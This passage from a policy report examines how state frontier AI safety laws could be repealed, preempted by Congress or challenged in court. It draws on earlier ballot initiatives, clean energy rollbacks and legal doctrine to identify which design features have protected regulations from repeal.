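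Legislators said the measure was unconstitutional, and Governor Dennis Daugaard said its sponsors had misled voters. The court ruling gave the constitutional argument some support, but legislators could have repaired the unconstitutional parts and kept the rest. They later passed narrower versions of some provisions, including a limit on lobbyists' gifts. The measure regulated many of the legislators who voted on its repeal, which is not true of a law on AI developers.

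Maine's legislature repealed a voter-approved surtax on high incomes in 2017, in a budget deal that ended a government shutdown. Florida's legislators barred patients from smoking the medical marijuana that voters had legalized, and lifted the ban after a court ruled against it.

Even a recent and decisive vote may not protect a law from repeal. In November 2024, about 58% of Missouri voters approved Proposition A, which raised the minimum wage and required paid sick leave. When the sick leave rules took effect on May 1, 2025, the legislature was already working to repeal them at the request of business groups, which called them costly for small employers. Two weeks later, Senate Republicans cut off debate to pass the repeal. Governor Mike Kehoe signed it in July, and workers stopped earning the leave on August 28.

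By Ballotpedia's count, legislatures had altered roughly three in ten of the initiative statutes that voters approved from 2010 through 2018. The count includes minor fixes as well as repeals, so it overstates how often legislators acted against the voters' wishes. It also does not measure how often legislators failed to fund initiatives.

Some state constitutions may protect initiatives more than legislators assume. *Constitutional Limits on Legislative Overrides of Statutory Initiatives in Ohio* (2025) argues that Ohio's constitution permits legislators to change an initiative only in ways that help it work and do not restrict it. On that reading, many of the changes Ohio legislators proposed to the state's 2023 marijuana law would be unconstitutional. Ohio legislators have generally acted as if they had more freedom to change initiatives.

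A safety group that won a frontier AI law by initiative outside California might have to win it again in the legislature. Developers would only need to persuade a majority of legislators, who may have no obligation to the group.

### Why some clean energy laws survived

The political scientist Leah Stokes studied a longer series of rollbacks in *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020). Between the late 1990s and the 2000s, many states required electric utilities to buy renewable power or to pay customers for electricity from their rooftop solar panels. Stokes used interviews and other records to trace what happened to these policies in four states.

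| State | Policy | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Renewable power target, 1999 | Large industrial power users, among others | Wind target survived, but regulators never enforced a later target for other sources |
| Kansas | 20% of capacity from renewables by 2020, passed in 2009 | Groups linked to the Koch brothers, the state Chamber of Commerce | Became voluntary in 2015 |
| Arizona | Payments to owners of rooftop solar panels | Arizona Public Service, the largest utility | Regulators cut the payments |
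| Ohio | Renewable power and efficiency targets, 2008 | Utilities and industrial power users | Frozen in 2014, cut sharply in 2019 |

Stokes explains the pattern with what she calls the "fog of enactment". When a legislature passes a complicated law, nobody can predict exactly what it will do. Utilities underestimated how fast renewable power would grow, so some barely fought the original bills. Once the laws began to cost them money, the utilities knew what was at stake and worked to weaken the laws.

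Utilities lobbied legislators and regulators. They and their allies also funded primary challengers, used front groups to shape public opinion, and sued. In Arizona, a utility helped elect members of the commission that regulated it. Ohio's 2019 law resulted from bribery as well as lobbying. A federal jury later convicted the House speaker, Larry Householder, over a $60 million bribery scheme that the utility FirstEnergy financed.

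A law's survival depended largely on how strong its beneficiaries were when opponents mobilized. In Texas, wind companies grew quickly, and landowners and rural counties came to depend on the income. They could defend the state's renewable energy target, and Texas soon exceeded it anyway. Kansas also had a wind industry, but the industry's leaders accepted a voluntary target in 2015 to avoid a proposed tax on wind power. Solar companies in Arizona were newer and poorer than the utility they faced.

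Four states are too few to show how often such laws fail, and Stokes chose cases where there had been a fight. The book is useful mainly for its account of the timing, which also fits Illinois's biometric law. That law faced little opposition in 2008, and businesses began a serious effort to change it only after workers filed lawsuits.

The effects of the frontier AI laws are less uncertain in one respect, because the laws mostly require what the largest developers already do. These companies know roughly what it costs to publish a framework, but much less about how an attorney general will treat a company that breaks one. They would learn this from a first lawsuit over a broken safety commitment or a first failed audit in Illinois, and either would also give them a specific grievance to take to legislators.

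## Can Congress or the courts displace state AI laws without a repeal?

Congress can override a state law by passing a federal one, and a federal court can block a state law that violates the US Constitution. Neither needs the consent of the state's legislators or voters. As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' frontier AI laws.

For a developer, one federal law could replace three state campaigns. Repealing the existing laws would take separate bills in California, New York and Illinois, and other states could still pass their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists frontier AI bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three enacted laws. A federal law could bind every state and would override even a stricter initiative approved by California's voters, because federal law outranks state constitutions. But most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in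 the Senate, so a federal law would be hard to pass and just as hard to undo.

### Floors and ceilings

Preemption can be express or implied. It is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Courts can also find conflict preemption, a form of implied preemption, when a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Disclosure laws rarely create a direct conflict, because a company can usually file one safety report with the federal government and another with California. Developers who want to displace California's SB 53 through preemption therefore need Congress to pass an express clause.

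A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling stops states from asking for more. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 72 hours and did not require audits:

| State rule | Under a federal floor | Under a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day incident reports | Companies must also meet the 72-hour deadline | Only the 72-hour deadline applies |
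| Illinois's yearly audits | Still required | Displaced |
| A future state law requiring licenses for new models | Allowed | Displaced |

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that made the ban their top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money. Opponents feared that a state would risk all its broadband funding, not just its share of a new $500 million fund. Four Republican senators were among the strongest critics, according to the Texas Tribune (2025).

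One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* that she then backed out and joined Democrats in moving to delete the provision. The Senate deleted it on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1.

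Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium, and the only vote against removing it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the whole budget bill, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Senators were also rejecting an unusually broad proposal. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the moratorium would have replaced the states' AI-specific laws "with essentially nothing." Public Citizen counted at least 200 such laws, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The moratorium could also have made SB 53, then still a bill, unenforceable from the day Newsom signed it.

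Republican leaders tried again that November, hoping to attach a moratorium to the annual defense bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents companies that would benefit, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 (S&P Global, 2025). Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the idea "controversial" in an interview with Fox News, and the attempt failed.

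### The executive order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted by WLF, a free-market legal group, 2026). It directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws the department considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on the list.

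The list was to include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 could qualify if a court accepted that argument, but the order does not suspend any state law. A president cannot preempt a state law by order; Congress has to pass a law, or an agency has to write a rule using power that Congress gave it. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

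Lawsuits can still put pressure on legislators. In Colorado, xAI's challenge added to the pressure for a rewrite, and the legislature passed the weaker replacement fifteen days after a court temporarily blocked the 2024 law. Opponents got most of what they wanted without a final ruling.

### The two House bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Section 121 would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Unlike the moratorium, the draft included federal requirements for published safety frameworks, incident reports, outside audits and whistleblower protections.

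Trahan's office explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) which state laws the draft would affect:

- It would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.
- It would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and the part of SB 942 that requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video.
- It would leave alone state laws on how people deploy and use AI, along with general laws on product liability, civil rights, privacy and copyright.

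The word "federalize" understates the change, because the bill drew no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would have kept a role, but they would have been enforcing Congress's rules. The boundary between development and deployment would also have caused disputes. For example, SB 53 requires a report when a company releases a model, and California could have argued that this duty concerned deployment and so survived.

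Brad Carson of Public First, who is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected that the draft takes the states' floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling." LawAI considered the draft the best federal framework so far but thought its broad preemption outweighed its benefits. It wanted a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. It would set a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The three frontier AI laws cover the same subjects, so the bill would probably preempt their main duties. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing group, praised the bill's "narrower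 preemption" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. ARI also preferred the bill to the June draft but still wanted what it called critical changes.

Some of the federal duties would be stricter than the state ones they replaced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed auditors, who would report at least every six months and judge whether a company's framework was adequate. Illinois requires an annual audit, largely against the company's own framework. The federal penalty for breaking the audit rules would be up to $1 million for each day of violation, so a company that refused its auditor access for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

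A state attorney general could sue under the audit section, but the case would stop if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. It could restart only if the federal case was dismissed without a binding resolution. A federal attorney general friendly to the industry could therefore sue, settle cheaply and probably end the state's case as well.

### Where federal action stood in December 2026

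Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were working on a separate Senate bill that would override state AI laws, but they had not published a text. They discussed requiring developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the federal government block the release of unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

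Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, soon raised public concerns about the talks, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By late September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. Cantwell then released her own principles, which gave the federal government a role in testing models, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

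| Federal action | State laws it would reach | Effect on the three frontier AI laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, with some exceptions in the final version | Would have blocked enforcement, at least in states that took the broadband money | Senate deleted it, 99–1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | Exposes them to lawsuits and funding threats | In force |
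| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | All three displaced, with federal duties in their place | Draft only |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk | Main duties probably displaced | In House committees in September |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with no text to show which | Unknown | Stalled |

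LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act from its referral to two House committees in July through September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Trump can still veto bills. WLF argued in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with Republicans controlling Congress and the White House. Another bare moratorium is therefore unlikely. A ceiling with real federal duties is more plausible, since several Democrats co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

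### The Commerce Clause argument

Companies can also challenge state AI laws in court without waiting for Congress. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and judges have long inferred that states may not unduly interfere with that trade, even where Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

A developer would argue that it trains a model once for the whole country, so California's rules control what happens in Texas. The Supreme Court made that argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The case concerned Proposition 12, a California initiative that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in cramped pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there faced the cost of changing their barns.

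The producers conceded that Proposition 12 did not favor Californian farmers. They asked the court for a rule against nearly all state laws that control business in other states, and all nine justices refused. Many ordinary state laws affect other states, and the dormant Commerce Clause mainly targets discrimination against out-of-state businesses.

The producers also relied on an older test, under which a court can strike down an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. They lost 5 to 4, but the majority did not agree on why. Three justices thought judges could not sensibly weigh farmers' costs against the humane treatment of animals. Six of the nine justices still accepted that courts could apply the test in some form, so an AI company could use it to challenge a state law.

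SB 53 would probably survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. The law treats companies alike wherever they are based, and most of the companies it covers are Californian. It doesn't require anyone to redesign a model, and writing reports costs a company with $500 million in revenue far less than rebuilding barns to comply with California's pork law costs a farmer. The challenge would be stronger against a law like SB 1047, which could have kept a model off the market, or if two states imposed duties that a company couldn't meet at the same time.

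### The compelled speech argument

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Disclosure laws often survive because of *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court applied a lenient test to rules that make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. The disclosure must be reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome. Outside that category, courts often apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. It requires a compelling purpose and a law narrowly designed to serve it.

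The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has decided several technology cases on either side of this line.

| Case | What the government required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) | Phone shops had to tell customers about federal guidelines on radiation exposure | Court let the rule stand |
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) | Online services had to assess the risk that children would see harmful content, and plan to reduce it | Probably unconstitutional |
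| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) | Social media companies had to report how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation | Probably unconstitutional |

Developers would compare SB 53's published frameworks to the reports in *X Corp.* In a framework, a company explains how it decides that a risk is catastrophic and how it will respond. Experts disagree about both, so developers could call the framework a compelled opinion on a controversial subject. They could also argue that the lenient test for commercial disclosures doesn't apply because a framework doesn't advertise anything.

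California would reply that the *X Corp.* reports were about a company's views on other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. *NetChoice* gives this argument some support. The judges objected that the state had defined the risk as exposure to speech it disliked, but suggested that requiring a business to report other kinds of risk from its services might be acceptable. SB 53 also lets each company decide what its framework says, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model that people could easily find elsewhere.

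AB 2013 has already provided a partial test. xAI sued over that law in December 2025, arguing among other things that its required summaries of training data were compelled speech. A federal judge declined to block the law in March 2026 while the case continued. The ruling only partly helps California defend SB 53, because SB 53 asks companies for judgments about risk rather than facts about training data.

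The requirement to publish a framework is the part of SB 53 most exposed to a court challenge. Incident reports go to a state agency and resemble those that airlines and drug makers already file, while the whistleblower rules restrict how companies treat employees and don't require publishing anything. A Ninth Circuit ruling against the framework would not bind courts in New York or Illinois, which belong to other circuits, though companies there would cite it. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to sue over laws they endorsed, but a trade association could sue on the industry's behalf, as NetChoice did in the children's case.

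### One national standard or many

Companies argue that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026), and the super PACs they fund campaign for a single framework. A better reason for a single framework is that a dangerous model can hurt people in any state, including those without a frontier AI law. Another is that federal agencies know more than states do about biological and nuclear weapons, and some of that knowledge is secret. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, while enforcing SB 53 would cost California about $2 million a year.

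The usual argument for state laws is that states can experiment and Congress can copy what works. The June draft borrowed most of its duties from the three states, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that it mainly adjusted their thresholds, definitions and penalties. A federal ceiling would stop further state experiments just as companies and regulators were learning whether the first ones worked. It could also leave a gap in audits, because the FRONTIER Act would let them start as late as a year after the government licensed its first suitable auditor. If preemption took effect by January 2028 and that license came in mid-2028, Illinois's audits would be void from January and federal ones might not begin until mid-2029.

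A federal floor would satisfy most of the arguments for national action, because it would protect people in every state and use federal expertise. It would not give companies uniform rules, but the three state laws are already so similar that uniformity would mainly help companies by blocking stricter laws that states haven't yet passed. Safety groups oppose a federal ceiling because it would block those laws. A compromise could delay preemption until federal audits were running, or let it expire after three years, as the June draft did. If preemption expired and Congress did nothing, California, New York and Illinois could enforce their laws again without another vote, unless their legislatures had repealed them.

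## Which design features have protected regulations from repeal?

Some regulations have survived decades of attacks from the companies they bind, while others with similar aims disappeared within a year or two. Political scientists often explain the difference by policy feedback, in which a law creates groups, habits and investments that help keep it in place. Galvin and Hacker review half a century of research on how policies reshape interest groups, government agencies and public attitudes. The usual example is Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. President Lyndon Johnson expected seniors to mobilize to protect their new benefits, according to Patashnik and Zelizer, and they have done so ever since.

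Safety regulations are harder to protect from repeal because they help everyone a little and cost a few companies a lot. *Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik, 2008) follows reforms of this type after they passed. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes them as made for the general public, without powerful groups behind them. Patashnik argues that lasting reforms break up the old "policy subsystem", the circle of officials, legislators and interest groups that controlled the policy.

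Patashnik argues that reforms are more likely to last when they break up the institutions and interests behind the old policy. Airline deregulation did this. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and new airlines and route networks soon depended on the open market. The 1996 farm law, which was meant to wean farmers off subsidies, left the farm lobby and the agriculture committees in place, and Congress restored price-linked payments in 2002. A law that only requires companies to publish safety plans would not break up existing institutions or interests, so by Patashnik's reasoning it would need some other protection from repeal.

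### How often laws disappear

William Howell and Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago tracked all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. They found that programs were often cut, altered or eliminated, and more often when control of Congress changed parties, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*.

Outright repeal of a major law is harder. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* summarizes a book he wrote with Nate Birkhead, for which they classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Repeals were the least likely of five types of bill to pass. The sponsor of a new law can add provisions until enough members support it, but a repeal offers only a return to the old policy. The risk of repeal is highest in a law's first ten years, and it rises most when a united party takes power after a long time in the minority.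 That is unlikely to happen soon in California, where Democrats have controlled the legislature for decades. The count excludes amendments, defunding and neglect, which weakened most of the state laws described earlier.

The best evidence on state policies comes from *How long do policy changes matter*, in which the economist Zach Freitas-Groff compares ballot measures since 1900 that passed or failed within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Chance largely decides votes that close, so later differences between the two groups probably come from whether the measures passed. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

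He found no evidence that policies win new supporters over time, though the theory of policy feedback predicts that they do. He argues that policies last because people stop paying attention after the vote. Policies that affected more people directly, or that got more news coverage beforehand, were less likely to last. He reports a similar but modest effect for policies likely to attract more interest after the vote. A frontier AI law can't rely on inattention to the same degree, because companies rarely forget a regulation that costs them money every year and public interest in AI is still growing.

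### Voter approval and a strict amendment clause

Sponsors of a California initiative decide how freely legislators can amend it. All four rules below allow only changes that further the law's purposes, but they differ in the vote required.

| Law | Subject | Vote needed in each house |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 65, 1986 | Warnings about toxic chemicals | Two-thirds |
| Proposition 103, 1988 | Insurance rates | Two-thirds |
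| Proposition 24, 2020 | Data privacy | Majority |
| Arizona's Voter Protection Act, 1998 | All later initiatives in the state | Three-fourths |

Proposition 103 has faced the most severe test. It cut many insurance rates by at least 20% and required insurers to get a state commissioner's approval before raising them. The legislature has since passed three amendments that helped insurers, and judges voided all three.

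The first amendment exempted surety insurers, which guarantee, for example, that a builder will finish a job. Amwest and four other surety companies lobbied for the exemption, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, and it passed both houses unanimously in 1990. In *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court presumed that the exemption was valid and looked for any reasonable way to read it as furthering the initiative's purposes. It found none, because voters had wanted the commissioner to approve nearly all rates. The bill's declaration that it merely clarified Proposition 103 did not change the result, because the initiative was already clear on the point.

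In 1998 an appeals court struck down a law that reduced the refunds insurers owed. A third amendment, SB 841, let insurers give a discount to drivers who had previously been insured by any company. Proposition 103 bars insurers from basing rates on whether a driver was previously insured, and a discount for everyone with past coverage works like a surcharge on everyone without it. Legislators passed SB 841 as an urgency statute, which exempted it from a referendum but not from Proposition 103's amendment clause. The California Court of Appeal voided it in *Foundation for Taxpayer etc. Rights v. Garamendi* (2005).

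Mercury Insurance, which had defended SB 841 in court, then had to ask voters for the change. It financed an initiative in 2010 and its chairman financed another in 2012, but both failed.

All three amendments would probably still be law if no group or official had been willing to challenge them in court. Voter Revolt, the group that wrote Proposition 103, joined the surety case to attack the exemption. The insurance commissioner appealed on the same side, while the state's attorney general defended the legislature. Consumer groups sued over SB 841, again with the commissioner's support.

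Proposition 103's clause also restrains only the legislature, so a regulator can weaken the voter-approved law in ways the legislature can't. In *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates*, Balber (2026) complained in October 2026 that new regulations created an alternative approval process that shut the public out of rate reviews. Balber leads Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that takes part in those reviews, so she has a stake in the argument.

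Arizona voters adopted their Voter Protection Act two years after approving a medical marijuana initiative that legislators then gutted. In 2022 the legislature asked for permission to change any initiative that a court had found partly unconstitutional, and 64% of voters refused, according to Ballotpedia's *Legislative alteration*. Legislators have still found ways around the act. After voters approved a surtax on high incomes in 2020, the legislature rewrote other parts of the tax code so that many business owners would avoid it. A court later struck down the surtax on other grounds.

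Rules that set only a vote threshold offer less protection. Nebraska requires two-thirds of the legislature to change an initiative, and in 2025 legislators met that threshold to exempt the smallest employers from a sick leave law that voters had approved months earlier. Michigan requires three-quarters, but only for laws that voters passed. In 2018 its legislators adopted two initiatives on wages and sick leave before the election, then weakened them by ordinary majority in the same session. Ballotpedia's *Legislatures considered 334 proposals related to initiative, referendum, and recall in 2024* reports that the state's supreme court ruled this unconstitutional in 2024 and restored the original texts. Workers had gone six years without the full benefits by then, and legislators amended both laws again in February 2025.

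### An enforcer with its own money

Legislators can weaken a law by underfunding it, so some sponsors write the enforcement budget into it. Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency and gave it $10 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Legislators can cut that sum only if the cut furthers the initiative's purposes, which would be hard to argue. The governor, the attorney general and the legislative leaders each appoint members of the agency's five-person board, so no single official controls it.

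The agency has both enforced the law and defended it. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million. In 2022, when a House committee approved a national privacy bill that would have overridden much of California's law, the agency's board voted to oppose it. The bill never reached the House floor, partly because California's representatives objected. An attorney general's office, which is responsible for many other statutes, might not have campaigned so hard for this one.

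An agency that is independent of the legislature can still be pressured. In 2025 the same board narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions and removed references to AI after businesses, legislators and Governor Newsom objected.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had stronger formal protection. Congress set it up in 2010 to draw its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the yearly budget, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. The next year, a new acting director told staff to stop work and declined to request more money. Congress then cut the cap on the bureau's funding by nearly half. Independent funding makes it hard for a hostile legislature to defund an enforcer, but a hostile appointee can still halt the agency's work.

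### Groups that the law pays or serves

In 2017 California's legislature raised the gasoline tax by 12 cents a gallon, along with other fuel taxes and vehicle charges, to pay for about $5 billion a year of road and transit work. A poll in spring 2018 found about half of voters in favor of repeal, and in June voters recalled Josh Newman, a state senator who had voted for the increase. But Proposition 6, which would have repealed it, got only 43% of the vote that November.

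Construction companies, building unions and local governments stood to lose projects, and they paid for most of a No campaign that spent more than $40 million. The Yes campaign had about $5 million. The No campaign could point to specific bridges and roads in each district that would lose funding.

The ballot title also helped the law survive. Attorney General Xavier Becerra began it with the loss of road repair funding and did not use the words "gas tax". That makes it hard to say how much the beneficiaries' spending affected the result, but few laws have had defenders with such a clear financial reason to fund a campaign.

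A law's beneficiaries need to gain more than they pay. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare to cover very large medical bills and charged better-off seniors for it, though many of them already had that coverage from former employers. Seniors, who had protected Medicare since the 1960s, protested so fiercely that Congress repealed the new benefit the following year.

Congress can cut a law's benefits even when the people receiving them are content. Ragusa predicted that the 2022 climate law's tax credits would probably survive a Republican Congress because factories and power projects in Republican districts relied on them, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal the credits prematurely. In July 2025 all but two House Republicans voted for a budget law that ended or shortened many of the credits. His forecast was more accurate for subsidies to chip makers, which Congress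 kept and in one case enlarged.

The 2010 Affordable Care Act, which expanded health insurance, lost provisions the same way. Scheffler (2024) lists major ones that Congress or the courts removed, some before they took effect and with little public notice. He attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which a choice that helps a law pass can make it easier to undo. For example, legislators postponed the start of the law's tax on expensive health plans for years to win votes, then delayed it twice more and repealed it in 2019 before anyone had paid it.

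### Private lawsuits

California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. If a business doesn't, anyone can sue it after giving 60 days' notice, unless public prosecutors have already taken the case. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and the person who sued gets a quarter of it. A company that sold one product without a warning for 100 days could owe $250,000, of which $62,500 would go to the plaintiff, and could also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

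Enforcement of Proposition 65 doesn't depend on the attorney general's budget or enthusiasm because private lawyers can bring cases, and those lawyers have a strong reason to fight any repeal. Proposition 103 similarly requires insurers to pay the fees of consumer advocates who contribute substantially to a rate review, so the law has in effect paid the people who defended it in court.

The same payments also create opposition to the law. Business owners call Proposition 65 plaintiffs bounty hunters, and many complain of settling weak claims because a trial would cost more. In 2006 the US House passed a bill that would have overridden the law's warnings on food, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2013 Governor Jerry Brown proposed limits on the lawsuits but gave up when business and environmental groups could not agree. The two-thirds vote required to amend the law prevented a broad rewrite,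 but legislators did pass a narrower change that year, which let bars, restaurants and parking garages avoid a lawsuit by posting the missing warning sign within 14 days and paying $500.

Ordinary statutes that allow private lawsuits have fared worse. Illinois cut the damages under its biometric privacy law after courts multiplied them, and California business groups used the threat of a ballot measure to win the 2024 deal on workers' lawsuits. In 2004 California voters passed Proposition 64, which stopped people who had lost no money or property from suing under the state's unfair competition law. Its supporters campaigned against "shakedown" suits, which were a more appealing target for voters than the consumer protections.

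### Costs already paid

Repeal can't refund money that a company has already spent. Suppose a power plant must install a $100 million filter that costs $5 million a year to run. Repeal before installation would save the owner $150 million over ten years, but repeal afterwards would save only $50 million and would help any competitor that had put off buying a filter.

In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that federal regulators should have considered the cost before deciding to limit mercury from coal plants, but by then most plants had complied. When the Trump administration moved to reverse the regulators' decision in 2018, the utilities' trade association asked it to leave the limits in place because its members had spent more than $18 billion to comply. The administration withdrew the legal justification in 2020 but kept the limits.

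Carmakers split for similar reasons in 2019. Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to keep cutting emissions while the federal government was planning to weaken its standards. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration against California's power to set its own standards.

The division among carmakers didn't last. California later required electric and other zero-emission models to make up 35% of new cars for the 2026 model year, rising to 100% by 2035. Past spending protects a rule only while it exceeds the remaining cost of compliance. Carmakers had invested billions in electric vehicles, but sales were falling short of the required share, so most of the cost still lay ahead. Their main trade association lobbied for repeal, and in June 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission the rule depended on.

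### Modest duties

A company has less to gain from repealing a rule that costs little to follow. Since 1986 the federal Toxics Release Inventory has required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, and the government publishes the figures. The program doesn't limit releases. It has lasted through several administrations that disliked regulation. In 2006 officials let more factories file a shorter form, but Congress reversed the change in 2009.

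Low compliance costs alone did not protect another disclosure rule. A 2010 law required federal regulators to make oil, gas and mining companies publish their payments to governments, so that citizens of resource-rich countries could see where the money went. The companies objected more to publishing the figures than to the paperwork, saying that publication would help foreign competitors. In February 2017, weeks after Republicans took full control of the government, Congress canceled the rule. The underlying law remained, and regulators issued a weaker rule in 2020.

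Freitas-Groff's data also provide little evidence that this feature protects policies from repeal. Neither his score for a policy's importance nor official estimates of its effect on public finances predicted whether the policy would last. His sample covers every kind of ballot measure, so the result may not hold for regulations that an industry would pay to remove.

Modest duties can also weaken the other protections. A company that has spent little on compliance has little investment to protect from repeal, and a rule that changes little gives few people a reason to defend it. People are unlikely to campaign to keep an annual reporting requirement, for example.

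### Did failed laws have the same features?

Lists like this one suffer from survivorship bias, since it is easy to find a reason why a famous law lasted. Patashnik similarly told the Niskanen Center, a policy institute, that government programs look immortal because people see only the ones that remain. The table shows whether eight laws have four of the features. It leaves out sunk costs and modest duties, which are harder to judge from a statute.

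| Law | Outcome | Strict amendment clause | Enforcer with its own money or mandate | Organized group paid or served | Private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 65 | Kept | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proposition 103 | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposition 24 | Kept | Yes | Yes | No | Only for data breaches |
| California's road tax | Kept | No | No | Yes | No |
| Missouri's sick leave law | Repealed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
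| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Weakened | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Funding cut | No | Yes | No | No |
| 2022 climate tax credits | Cut | No | No | Yes | No |

Three of the four features appear in laws that failed as well as in laws that survived. The fourth, the amendment clause, appears only in laws that survived. But all three laws with that clause are Californian, and a different choice of laws might have given a different pattern.

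Proposition 103 offers better evidence than a list of surviving laws, because the legislature tried to weaken it. All three amendments passed both houses, one with no opposing votes, and each would have stood if Proposition 103 had been an ordinary statute.

Comparisons among states also suggest that limits on legislative changes protect initiatives. Ballotpedia's *How many times have state legislatures amended or repealed citizen initiatives* counts 152 initiatives that voters approved from 2010 through 2023, including three in Washington, DC. Legislators had amended 24 and repealed key parts of five. The states with the highest rates of amendment or repeal were Idaho, Utah, Montana, Oregon and Maine, and none of them restricts what legislators may do to an initiative. Idaho's rate was 100%, but it had only one initiative, which was amended. The figures also predate the 2025 rollbacks in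 Missouri and Nebraska.

Voters can sometimes defend an initiative that has no clause protecting it from the legislature, as they did in Maine. After the legislature voted to delay a new voting system that an initiative had created, opponents of the delay had to run a second campaign. They collected signatures for a referendum and won it in June 2018, according to Ballotpedia News.

### The case against locking a law in

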